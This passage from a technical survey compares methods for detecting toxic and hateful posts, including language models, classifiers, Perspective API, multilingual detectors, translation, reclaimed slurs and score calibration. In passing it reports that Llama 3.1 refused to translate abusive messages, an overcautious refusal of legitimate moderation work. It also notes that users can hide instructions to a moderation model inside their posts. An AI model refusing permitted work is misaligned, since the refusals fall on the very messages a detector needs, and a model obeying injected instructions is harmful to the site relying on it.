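Sol was clearly better than DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, on the texts written to fool detectors. DistilBERT did better on both sets of real posts because it had been trained on labels from the same annotators who labeled the test posts. Part of its advantage comes from having learned what those annotators counted as toxic, which is what a site wants if the annotators are its own moderators.

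The advantage disappears on other data. DistilBERT trained on the YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments scored 0.273 on HateCheck. A site without its own labelled data is therefore better off with a strong language model than with a classifier trained on another site's data. The HateCheck scores also suggest that current models have largely overcome the problems BERT had with negation and quotation in 2020, although HateCheck has been public for years and may have been in their training data.

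Separating hateful posts from offensive ones is still difficult. When models classified HateXplain's posts as hateful, offensive or normal, logistic regression with TF-IDF scored 0.639, DistilBERT 0.629 and Sol 0.604. Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful. Luna, which only had to separate hate from everything else, found 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-5.1 had shown the same pattern on a random sample of tweets. In that test it also returned only a yes or no, which can't be used to rank posts in a moderator's queue.

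Costs vary far more than scores. Classifying 1,000 HateCheck messages cost $1.177 with Sol, $0.120 with Luna and $0.033 with Jev. At ten million such messages a day, the daily cost would be about $11,800, $1,200 and $330. Longer messages would cost more. A moderator who earns $20 an hour and judges 100 tweets in that time costs 20 cents a tweet, about 170 times as much as Sol. Sol took 1.4 seconds per message and Jev a third of a second, so both are fast enough to warn a writer before a comment appears.

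A site can also combine models. Paschalides and colleagues used a fast local model, Laya, and sent Sol only the messages that Laya classified with the least confidence. Macro F1 rose on all three datasets they tried, though they call this analysis exploratory.

### Written policies as instructions

The main attraction of a language model is that a site can change its rules by editing a sentence. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two policies that show how much the wording can affect decisions. Under the permissive policy, the model should remove only posts that explicitly dehumanize people because of characteristics such as race or religion. Under the strict one, it should remove anything that could be considered disrespectful to anyone, including when in doubt. The reply about the muppet should stay up under the permissive policy and be removed under the strict one.

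Models do not follow such instructions reliably. Paschalides and colleagues tested the decision models and one model trained to apply written policies, with and without each dataset's definition. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a decision model's answers. Agreement with the labels improved significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons, worsened significantly in 8, and showed no clear change in 12. Some answers that disagreed with the labels may have followed the definition correctly where the annotators had not. The test did not include Sol or Luna, which may follow definitions better.

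They also split each definition into separate questions, such as whether a message targets a group and whether it is abusive. This makes decisions easier to review because reviewers can see which condition failed. But splitting the definitions improved macro F1 in only 6 of 30 comparisons, lowered it in 11, and never significantly helped Sol or Luna.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that strong models are often more consistent than crowd workers, though not always more accurate. But small changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter a model's decisions on unchanged messages, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt is too unstable without further safeguards, partly because users can hide instructions to the model in their posts.

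Labelled examples help here as well. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) uses them to write a more detailed rulebook. When Gemini 4 Argon drafted the rules, this approach reached a macro F1 of 0.684 on HateXplain's three labels. Logistic regression scored 0.639, but on a different and apparently much larger set of posts.

Another approach is to look up similar past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, embedded each new message, found the five past cases with the highest cosine similarity, and added them and their outcomes to the model's input. Jev generally made better decisions with these precedents, while Laya often just flagged more or fewer messages. *Case as Judge* replaces the language model in the final step with a vote among sufficiently similar cases, so moderators change the policy by relabelling cases. The past cases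 serve much the same purpose as Gordeev's seed words, except that each is a whole message with a decision attached.

### The Oversight Board's call for comments

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for public comments on such systems in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October. The Board hopes for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also lists bias, invented output, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language as known risks. Its questions include how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit the systems. The Board has had confidential access to Meta's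 system, but its call for comments gives no error rates for it.

The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes examples from CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online. One is a juice-box emoji that stands for "Jews" because the words sound alike. In another, commenters praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy" under a news report about murdered Israeli embassy workers. A model that receives only the comment may not detect the problem, and a better model cannot make up for the missing post. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often current models fail.

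Whether a message is harmless can also depend on context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests language models and Perspective on slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Even models that could often recognise such use tended to treat it as hateful. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, almost never recognised it and labelled only 37% of the messages correctly.

### Matching methods to situations

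| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule bans particular words | Word list | Meta's lists found over 80% of profanity, but had half the F1 of a trained classifier on abuse in general |
| Thousands of labelled messages, huge volume, little computing power | Logistic regression with TF-IDF | 0.8 ms per comment in Mohammad's test, and a higher score than GPT-6 Sol on HateXplain's three labels |
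| Labelled messages, and abuse that often avoids obvious insults | Transformer trained on those messages | ROC-AUC of 0.935 for ALBERT on text alone, against 0.785 for the best classifier using TF-IDF |
| Labelled messages in several languages, and rules that may change | Embeddings with a small classifier | 77% to 92% accuracy in three languages, with little loss at 32 numbers per message |
| Written rules but no labelled messages | Large language model, checked on a sample labelled under those rules | GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck, and DistilBERT trained on other data 0.273 |
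| Large volume with a minority of difficult messages | Fast model first, stronger model for uncertain cases | Passing Laya's least confident cases to Sol raised macro F1 on all three datasets tried |
| Reclaimed slurs, or comments that make sense only beside the original post | Human review with the conversation visible | Models in *Policy Over Purpose* often treated reclaimed slurs as hateful |

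## Building detectors for languages other than English

Gordeev's random forest labelled 88.40% of his 4chan messages correctly but only 59.13% of those from 2ch.hk. He suggested that Russian grammar caused the difference. If so, detectors for other languages with many word endings, such as Polish or Turkish, will probably have similar trouble. But the difference may also be due to his stemmer, his seed words, the number of labelled messages or chance.

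### Why the Russian detector did badly

The 29-point gap between English and Russian is too large to be due to chance alone. With 103 English and 131 Russian test messages, its 95% interval runs from 19 to 40 points. However, the share of aggressive messages in each test set is unknown, and a difference in those shares could account for part of the gap. If 80% of the English messages had the same label but only 55% of the Russian ones did, a classifier that always chose the more common label would score 25 points higher in English.

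Word endings are a difficulty in languages such as Russian. "Козел" means "billy goat" and is also an insult, roughly "jerk". The Russian noun has ten forms because its ending changes with its number and its role in the sentence, while "jerk" has only one other common form, "jerks". The counts below are invented and describe a small forum where the word appears 40 times.

| Form | Typical role | Uses | After stemming |
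|---|---|---|---|
| козел | subject | 12 | козел |
| козла | object, or "of" | 6 | козл |
| козлу | "to" | 3 | козл |
| козлом | "with" or "as" | 2 | козл |
| козле | "about" | 1 | козл |
| козлы | subject, plural | 8 | козл |
| козлов | object, or "of", plural | 5 | козл |
| козлам | "to", plural | 2 | козл |
| козлами | "with" or "as", plural | 1 | козл |
| козлах | "about", plural | 0 | козл |

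Gordeev trained his word vectors with Gensim, which by default ignores any word that occurs fewer than five times. Without stemming, only four of these forms would get a vector, each learned from 5 to 12 uses, and the nine uses of the other forms would be ignored.

But Gordeev did use a stemmer, Snowball, which removes endings by fixed rules. It would leave two stems, "козл" with 28 uses and "козел" with 12, because the "е" drops out in most forms and Snowball has no rule connecting them. This is crude, but it combines most of the counts that were split between forms. Gordeev's collection also had more than a million Russian messages, so common insults would have occurred often enough even with several stems each.

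A shortage of labels is also an incomplete explanation. Gordeev had more labelled messages and 76% more unlabelled text in Russian than in English. He argued that Russian needs more of both because each word has more forms. This is reasonable for the unlabelled text, from which the program learned its vectors, but less convincing for the labels. The forest received only distances and lengths, not the words themselves, and it received as many of these per message in Russian as in English.

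The seeds are a more likely cause. Most obscene posts in the 2015 sample from 2ch.hk were not aggressive, so if the five Russian seeds were obscenities, as the two English ones were, closeness to them was weak evidence of aggression. The forest did just as badly on English film reviews, where it lacked good seeds, so bad seeds can make the method fail in English too.

The seeds do not fully explain the lower accuracy on Russian. The convolutional network used no seeds, yet it classified only 66.68% of the Russian messages correctly, compared with 81.39% of the English ones. If its test sets were the same size as the forest's, the interval for that gap runs from about 4 to 26 percentage points. The remaining difference could come from subtler insults on 2ch.hk, less consistent labels, or a different share of aggressive messages.

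### A much better result in Russian

Smetanin (2020) used the Kaggle collection of comments from 2ch.hk and Pikabu to show that a detector can do well in Russian. His best model was RuBERT, a version of BERT adapted to Russian at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. He trained it on 80% of the comments, and it reached an F1 of 92.20% on the other 20%. Judging by the published precision and recall, this is probably an average over the two labels. If so, its accuracy was about 93%, compared with 66.5% for a program that flagged nothing.

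RuBERT splits rare words into pieces, so "козлами" might become "козл" and "ами", and different forms of a noun can share a piece. Its earlier training also gives it a good deal of information about Russian. But Smetanin's simplest classifier, a naive Bayes model, is even better evidence that word endings were not the obstacle. It treats every spelling as a separate word, and Smetanin mentions no stemming, yet its F1 was 83.21%. With about 11,500 training comments, ten times as many as Gordeev had, simple word counts were enough for a fairly good result.

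Smetanin's 92% is an F1 score for toxicity and Gordeev's 59% is accuracy for aggression, so the two are not directly comparable. Smetanin's toxic comments may also have been easier to recognise, because they contained many obscenities and an unknown share came from Pikabu, a more conventional site.

The comparison shows that Russian grammar doesn't prevent a good result, but not how much of the improvement came from RuBERT, the extra labels or easier messages. Gordeev's labelled messages are not public, but Smetanin's are, so a researcher could find out by running the old forest with its five seeds on the newer comments.

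### Translating messages into English

Few languages have as many labelled comments as Russian, and the detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested on random tweets performed worst on non-European languages. A site without labelled messages in a language can translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the translation.

Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested 27 combinations of translation systems and classifiers on 17 languages. They compared these with ready-made classifiers that accept the original language but were trained on other kinds of data. In 13 of the 16 languages where such a classifier was available, the best translation-based combination had the higher ROC-AUC. The table gives the results for the languages in which the detectors worked at all. Its last column shows classifiers trained on the same dataset as the test.

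| Language | Original text, ready-made classifier | Translated text | Original text, classifier trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
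| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

In the other six languages, every score was below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Four of translation's 13 wins are among these. In Kannada, for example, translation won by 0.45 to 0.42. The Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu and Hindi comments all come from one dataset, with more than 5,000 test comments per language, so chance cannot explain such low scores. The labels might have been reversed by mistake, but whatever the cause, these four wins are not evidence that translation works better. Without the six languages, translation won in nine of the remaining ten, which is a stronger result, but most of those ten languages have plenty of text online.

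The comparison also favours translation slightly, because Bell and colleagues chose the best combination for each language after seeing the test results, and there were more combinations with translation than without. The same multilingual classifier did better on the translated text than on the original in 12 of the 16 languages.

When labelled messages from the same source are available, translation loses most of its advantage. It beat the classifiers trained on the same dataset in only three of seven languages. The Russian score of 0.97 is probably too high, though, because the classifier was tested on all 14,412 comments in the Kaggle dataset it had learned from, according to *Translate, then Detect*. The Amharic score of 0.99 is also odd, since Amharic had by far the least web text of the 17 languages and the benefit of translation generally grew with the amount of text.

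Translation helped most where the translations were good. A poor translation can add an insult or remove one, for instance by turning "Козел, читай правила" into "Goat, read the rules". Dan and colleagues warn that errors are especially likely with dialects, mixed languages and words with many forms.

A language model may also refuse to translate abuse. This is worse than an ordinary translation error, because the refusals fall mainly on the messages the detector is supposed to find. Bell and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024. They trained it further on translation examples, which reduced refusals in all 17 languages and raised the ROC-AUC in 11. Most of the gains were in languages with a lot of online text, and scores fell in some of the others.

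For nine of the eleven languages in the table, the best translations came from GPT-4o, a large language model. A site that sends every message to such a model for translation could instead ask it whether the message is toxic. Bell and colleagues tried this only with Llama 3.1, which did worse than translation followed by an English classifier in six of seven languages with little online text. Both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are now far behind the best models. Translation makes most sense for a site that already has a good English classifier and a cheap translation system.

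### Training one model for many languages

Jigsaw used to train a separate Perspective model for each language. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the single transformer that replaced this approach for new languages. It takes bytes, the units in which computers store text, as input instead of words or pieces of words. A Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three, so "козел" is ten bytes long.

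The model first combines neighbouring bytes. At each position i, it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and computes a vector for each block. It then scores the blocks, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

x̂ᵢ = Σ_b P_b,ᵢ × X_b,ᵢ, where b is the block size, from 1 to 4

X is the vector of a block and P is its weight. If two-byte blocks are the most informative in some stretch of text, as they might be in Russian, training can give them more weight there. The model then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence and makes the model faster, and passes the result to an ordinary transformer. It needs no fixed vocabulary. Writing "muppet" as "mupp3t" changes one byte, whereas a program that splits text into known pieces might split the two spellings completely differently.

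Jigsaw first trained the model to restore short stretches of text deleted from general web pages and from about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trained it to detect toxicity using 38 million labelled comments, most of them in English. The table compares the ROC-AUC of the larger of Jigsaw's two versions with that of a multilingual BERT trained on the same comments and that of mT5, a general multilingual transformer of about the same size as Jigsaw's larger version.

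| Language | Multilingual BERT | mT5 | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Czech | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Dutch | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.947 |
| English | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.832 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Indonesian | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.916 |
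| Polish | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.896 |
| Portuguese | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.888 |
| Russian | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.919 |

Reading text as bytes probably explains only a small part of the improvement over BERT. The mT5 model splits text into pieces of words, as BERT does, and its average was only 1.3 points below the byte-level model's. In Russian, Perspective's older single-language model matched the byte-level model's score of 0.907.

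The new model's main advantage was that it let Jigsaw support more languages. In December 2021 Jigsaw used it to launch detectors for Arabic, simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Polish and "Hinglish", a mixture of English with Hindi in Latin letters. The convolutional networks and BERT models it had tried earlier for these ten had never met its standards. Some were too inaccurate overall, some did badly on tests for bias against particular groups, and others were too slow to answer in real time. Lees and colleagues don't say which candidates failed for which reason, but BERT's score of 0.649 in Japanese is clearly low.

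The new model also had bias problems that the averages in the table don't show. One test compared harmless sentences that mention a group with toxic sentences that don't. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the ROC-AUC was 0.5 or lower, so the model was no better than chance at scoring the toxic sentences above the harmless ones. A site using the model in those languages would risk hiding ordinary posts by gay people.

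The scores in the table may also be too favourable because Jigsaw appears to have translated some of the comments before people labelled them. A translated comment contains insults first written in another language, and probably fewer that exist only in Japanese or Polish.

### Jigsaw's multilingual competition

Translation can also help during training. In 2020 Jigsaw ran a Kaggle competition with test comments in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish, but labelled training comments only in English. Many participants translated the English comments and trained on the translations. A detector trained this way doesn't need a translator when it is in use, which saves time and avoids refusals to translate.

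The winning entry combined several very large models and had a ROC-AUC of 0.954. Lees and colleagues estimate that it had more than five billion parameters in total. Their own model, with about 268 million, reached 0.937 after training on translated comments that participants had shared. For a service that must score comments within a fraction of a second, the smaller model is worth the loss of less than two points.

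### Messages in two languages

Separate models for each language also perform poorly on code-switching, the mixing of languages within a message. An example is "Tum bilkul muppet ho, read the rules", in which the Hindi part means "you are a complete muppet". If a program picks one model per message, the Hindi model may not recognize "muppet", and the English model will not recognize the Hindi words around it.

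Lees and colleagues tested the models on 32,196 comments in which at least two languages each made up a quarter or more of the text. The byte-level model had a ROC-AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.716 for the earlier Perspective models. On 1,664 mixed-language comments from the Kaggle competition, the figures were 0.945 and 0.752.

Much of this difference comes from gaps in the older service's language support rather than from mixing. The researchers identified the main language of each comment and sent it to the matching Perspective model, or to the English model if Perspective did not support that language. About a quarter of the 32,196 comments contained Hindi in Latin letters and a fifth contained Indonesian, and the older service supported neither. It would have done badly on many of these comments even if they had been entirely in one language. The comparison with mT5, which scored 0.873,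 is fairer and suggests a gain of about three points. About 97% of the comments also contained English, so the test provides little evidence about other mixtures, such as Russian with Ukrainian.

### Transferring from a few languages to many

Even Jigsaw's approach needs labelled comments in many languages. OmniTOX, Meta's detector for 1,600 languages, combines sentence embeddings with a small classifier. Its embedding model, OmniSONAR, gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. If "You are an idiot" and its Swahili translation have nearly the same embedding, a classifier trained to flag the English sentence will also flag the Swahili one.

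The classifier has only about 590,000 weights, and Alastruey and colleagues trained it in about five minutes. The full training set had 60,194 examples in 30 languages, with about 40% in English and Spanish. To measure how well toxicity detection transfers across languages, they also trained a version on English and Spanish alone and tested it on all 30 languages.

This version had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.82. The same classifier reached 0.85 when trained on all 30 languages, and further tuning raised that to 0.86. Leaving out labels in 28 languages therefore lowered the mean score by only about 0.03. Replacing an older sentence model with OmniSONAR produced about 90% of the overall improvement over Meta's previous detector, so someone with a limited budget should probably put more effort into choosing the sentence model than into the classifier.

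Scores for individual languages varied widely around the average, from 0.623 to 0.974 for the version trained on English and Spanish. Some of this range is due to chance, since most languages had only 137 to 245 test examples, but 0.623 is still poor. The test may also be easier than real use, because many of the recordings were selected with the help of Meta's word lists, which translators had built from an English one, and insults with an English counterpart should transfer best from English.

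Many of the untested languages have little text for OmniSONAR to learn from, so the average over 30 languages is more likely to overstate than understate OmniTOX's performance on them. OmniSONAR also learned to represent meaning in general rather than toxicity in particular, so its representations of "Please leave" and a vulgar equivalent could be too similar for a detector to distinguish reliably.

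### Local insults, dialects and spelling

A sentence model correctly places "школьник" close to "schoolboy", but a detector can learn that the word is an insult on 2ch.hk only from text on that forum or similar ones. Even an excellent translator would not help without context showing that the writer was addressing an adult. Bell and colleagues make the same point about slurs and taboos that have no equivalent in another language. Large language models may have learned many such insults from their training text, but a site should check this for its own forum.

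Dialects cause similar problems because most training text is in the standard language. Arabic is the only language in the table of translation results for which translation did worse than a ready-made classifier, and the Arabic dataset consisted of tweets in the Levantine dialect. This fits the idea that dialects are harder to translate, but a single dataset is weak evidence.

Romanised spelling, in which people use Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, is easier to handle. "Kozel" shares no bytes with "козел", so a model can't match the two by spelling alone and needs training examples of both. With romanised Hindi in its training data, Jigsaw's model scored 0.968, almost as high as in English.

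The training examples have to match how people write, though. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, removed every Hinglish training example that contained Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, because people write Hinglish almost entirely in Latin letters. Even so, their system did worst in Hinglish among the six languages for which it had no training examples written by people. The system rewrites toxic messages politely, so its scores do not measure detection.

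### Reclaimed slurs in Italian, Spanish and English

Nineteen teams took part in a competition at EVALITA 2026, an Italian evaluation campaign for language software, that tested whether programs can recognise reclaimed slurs. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected posts containing words for LGBTQ+ people and had five native speakers judge whether each post used those words in a reclaimed way. The last column of the table is the macro F1 of a program that never labels a post as reclaimed.

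| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Best macro F1 | Macro F1 with no post labelled reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.778 | 0.46 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.642 | 0.48 |

English came last, which is unusual, and the labels are probably the main reason. With an alpha of 0.16, the annotators agreed only slightly more often than by chance, so a three-to-two majority may have decided many of the English labels. A classifier cannot predict such labels reliably, however well it handles English. English also had the fewest reclaimed examples for training.

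The Italian task was easier partly because some words strongly predicted whether a post was reclaimed. "Forcio", a scrambled spelling of a common slur, and its variants appeared only in reclaimed posts. Only five of the 456 Italian test posts containing "trans" were reclaimed. A program could do quite well by memorising these words, without learning anything general about reclamation. The organisers also selected posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and a detector that relies on these would miss reclaimed slurs in everyday conversation.

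Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică (2026), in *NetGuardAI at MultiPRIDE*, used the same small multilingual transformer to detect posts that reclaim slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. Its macro F1 was 0.854 in Italian, 0.648 in Spanish and 0.548 in English, where its F1 for reclaimed posts alone was only 0.187. They attribute the Italian result to phrases such as "sono" ("I am") next to the slur. In English, people often discussed the slurs as words, which is hard to distinguish from reclaiming them. The system also mislabelled some Italian posts as reclaimed when the writers were reporting homophobic abuse that others had shouted.

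*KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that made different errors in different languages. It often misclassified irony and hypothetical or theoretical discussion in English, and it mostly missed affectionate uses among friends in Italian. Fixing the English errors would therefore not necessarily help in Italian.

Adding users' profile descriptions to the text did not reliably help systems detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish, even though whether a slur is reclaimed depends heavily on who is writing. More than half of the systems tried both with and without the descriptions did worse with them, and none gained more than about three points. Many descriptions contained only phrases such as "Music lover", which give no information about the writer's identity.

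The best English system, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, was the only winner that relied on a large language model. Newer models may do better, but low agreement among annotators limits how much any score on the English posts can improve. A moderator who knows the people in a conversation has information that none of these systems had.

### Labels that mean different things

Comparisons of detectors across languages often mix differences in language with differences in how the datasets define abuse. Bell and colleagues used a hate speech dataset for Amharic, an offensive language dataset for German and a toxicity dataset for French, and expected the distinction to make little difference. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, however, offensive posts were about 15 times as common as hateful ones. If a toxicity classifier gives high scores to insults that are labelled harmless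 in a hate speech dataset, its ROC-AUC falls even if it detects toxicity in that language perfectly. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their results show general trends, not how well translation works in any particular language.

A site can avoid this problem by labelling a test sample from its own forum under its own rules. Translation, multilingual training and transfer reduce the number of labels needed to build a detector, but not the number needed to test it. If a detector finds 80 of 100 toxic messages, the 95% interval for its recall is 71% to 87%, which is precise enough for many decisions. On a forum where 2% of messages are toxic, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen messages to find those 100.

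## Setting thresholds and keeping scores comparable

A site can respond to a detector's score by removing the message, sending it to a moderator, warning the writer before the message appears, or leaving it alone. A wrongful removal does more harm than a needless warning, so each action needs its own threshold.

In Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the default threshold for warning a writer is 0.8. Some sites also use a low threshold to save moderators' time. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes tools that publish comments below a chosen score without human review. It also describes Tune, a browser extension that lets readers hide comments above a level they choose without removing them from the site.

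### Ten messages and two thresholds

The messages and scores below are invented.

| Message | Score | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|
| "Get off this forum, you muppet." | 0.93 | Yes |
| "Shut up, nobody wants you here." | 0.88 | Yes |
| "Only an idiot would buy that flour." | 0.84 | Yes |
| "'You muppet' is no way to greet a beginner." | 0.76 | No |
| "This damn oven burned my loaf again." | 0.66 | No |
| "People like you shouldn't be allowed to cook." | 0.52 | Yes |
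| "I finally finished *The Idiot*." | 0.41 | No |
| "Well done, you've invented the brick." | 0.23 | Yes |
| "Try a little less salt." | 0.08 | No |
| "Thanks, that worked!" | 0.02 | No |

| Threshold | Messages flagged | Toxic messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches one more toxic message but adds two false alarms. The site could use both thresholds, holding back messages above 0.8 and sending those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a moderator, who would read three messages to find the one that is toxic. The sarcastic remark about the brick would still get through. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the message about Dostoevsky's novel.

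If the scores were true probabilities, the site could calculate its threshold from the harm each mistake does. Let F be the harm of removing a harmless message and M the harm of leaving up a toxic one. If a message has a probability p of being toxic, removing it does an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it up does p × M. Removal is therefore better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful removal is four times as harmful as a toxic message left up, the threshold for removal is 0.8. If a needless warning is a quarter as harmful as a toxic message left up, and writers always heed warnings, the threshold for a warning is 0.2. But detectors' scores are often not true probabilities.

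### Why 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the share of messages that are toxic, so that about 70 of every 100 messages scoring 0.7 are toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested the calibration of Perspective API, Jigsaw's scoring service. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They drew 1,000 of these, 50 from each score interval of 0.05, and had five people label each one.

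Depending on the annotator, between 12 and 103 of these 1,000 tweets were toxic, whereas Perspective's scores implied that about half were. A score of 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20% chance that most of the five annotators would call the tweet toxic. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.899. A classifier can rank well without being calibrated, because halving every score would change the probabilities but not the order.

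The scores may have been too high because of how Jigsaw scaled them. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw adjusted them on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Suppose a score s is an accurate probability on that dataset. On a site where a share h of messages is toxic, but toxic and harmless messages otherwise get the same scores as before, the probability becomes:

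p = s × h / (s × h + (1 − s) × (1 − h))

With s = 0.7 and h = 0.1, this gives 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21%, which is close to what Vidgen and colleagues found. The match may be partly coincidence, because they do not report what share of all the election tweets was toxic, and their annotators may have been more lenient than Jigsaw's.

Rieder and Skop point out that Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. Even a calibrated score would therefore not measure how severe a message is, and a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

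To recalibrate a detector, researchers label a sample and fit a curve that converts each score into the share of messages that people found toxic. One method, isotonic regression, requires only that the curve never falls as the score rises. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a smoother curve to 80% of their labels and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of this improvement probably came simply from lowering the scores, because nearly all the tweets were harmless.

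Recalibration can't make a weak detector accurate. When Vidgen and colleagues recalibrated a hate speech classifier from Davidson and colleagues, even its highest scores corresponded to a probability of hate below 40%. If a site used the classifier to remove tweets automatically, most of the removed tweets would not be hateful, whatever threshold it chose.

Calibrated probabilities also let researchers estimate the number of toxic messages without choosing a threshold, by adding up the probabilities. Fifty tweets that each have a 20% chance of being toxic should contain about ten toxic ones. With a threshold, the count can depend heavily on where the researcher sets it. For example, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets scoring above 0.8 but ten scoring above 0.7. Adding up uncalibrated scores can also give a total that is far off. In a simulation in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and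 Resnick, 2024), 20% of items belonged to the class being counted. The raw scores gave an estimate of 39.7%, and the calibrated ones gave 20.4%.

### How Perspective API became a standard

Jigsaw, which began in 2010 as Google Ideas, opened its comment-scoring service, Perspective, in 2017. Rieder and Skop trace the service to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women harassed by the Gamergate campaign. To train Perspective's main toxicity model, Jigsaw had at least ten crowd workers rate each comment without seeing the surrounding conversation. It also used 16 million moderated comments shared by *The New York Times* to build further scores, including one for how likely the newspaper's moderators were to reject a comment.

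Perspective was free and easy to adopt. A program could send it unprocessed text and receive a score in about a tenth of a second. It eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw also published advice on thresholds and some documentation of its models, which few commercial services did. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that *The New York Times*, Vox Media and the comment company OpenWeb built it into their systems. Its popularity gave researchers another reason to use it, because they could compare their scores with those in earlier studies.

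Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation, because its models would always make some mistakes, and against using scores to judge a person's character. But its documentation didn't mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A long, polite comment that ended in an insult could therefore get a low score.

### Higher scores for German

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, scored about 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.026 in Italian. To check whether the German tweets scored higher because they were ruder, the researchers machine-translated them into English and scored them again, and the median fell to 0.012.

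In random samples of 10,000 tweets per language, the typical German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its English translation, while the typical Italian tweet scored almost the same as its translation (a median difference of −0.006). If the German gap arose because machine translation made the text milder, for example by leaving out swearwords, the Italian tweets should also have scored lower in English.

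The translation program might still have softened German more than Italian. Nogara and colleagues therefore also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and report similar results. Softening alone would not make the German translations score higher, so this is strong evidence that German itself raised the scores.

Other signs point to a fault in the model. A few exact values made up more than 10% of all the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, while scores elsewhere were spread smoothly. Tweets without letters such as "ä" and "ö" showed the same pattern, so those letters were not the cause. German Wikipedia summaries, which are rarely rude, also scored higher than English ones.

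Most of these tweets scored far below any usual threshold, so the medians alone do not show how many tweets a site would remove. Nogara and colleagues counted the tweets above various thresholds in German and in English translation. They report that a site would moderate about four times as many tweets in German on average, and ten times as many at a threshold of 0.7. The fourfold figure may be too low, because it comes from a median increase of 430%, which would mean more than five times as many. They compared Perspective's scores with each other, not with human labels, so the experiment shows that the same threshold has different effects in the two languages, but not which threshold would be right for either.

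The differences between languages vary from sentence to sentence, so subtracting a fixed amount from every German score wouldn't solve the problem. Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, translated 50 clearly toxic English sentences into five languages. The average score was higher in German and Portuguese than in English, but 16 of the 50 sentences scored no higher in Portuguese. "I say I like women, but I don't" rose from 0.31 to 0.67 in Portuguese, while a sentence calling for the removal of Hindus fell from 0.74 to 0.28. Perspective could also score abuse far too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

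### Scores that changed after retraining

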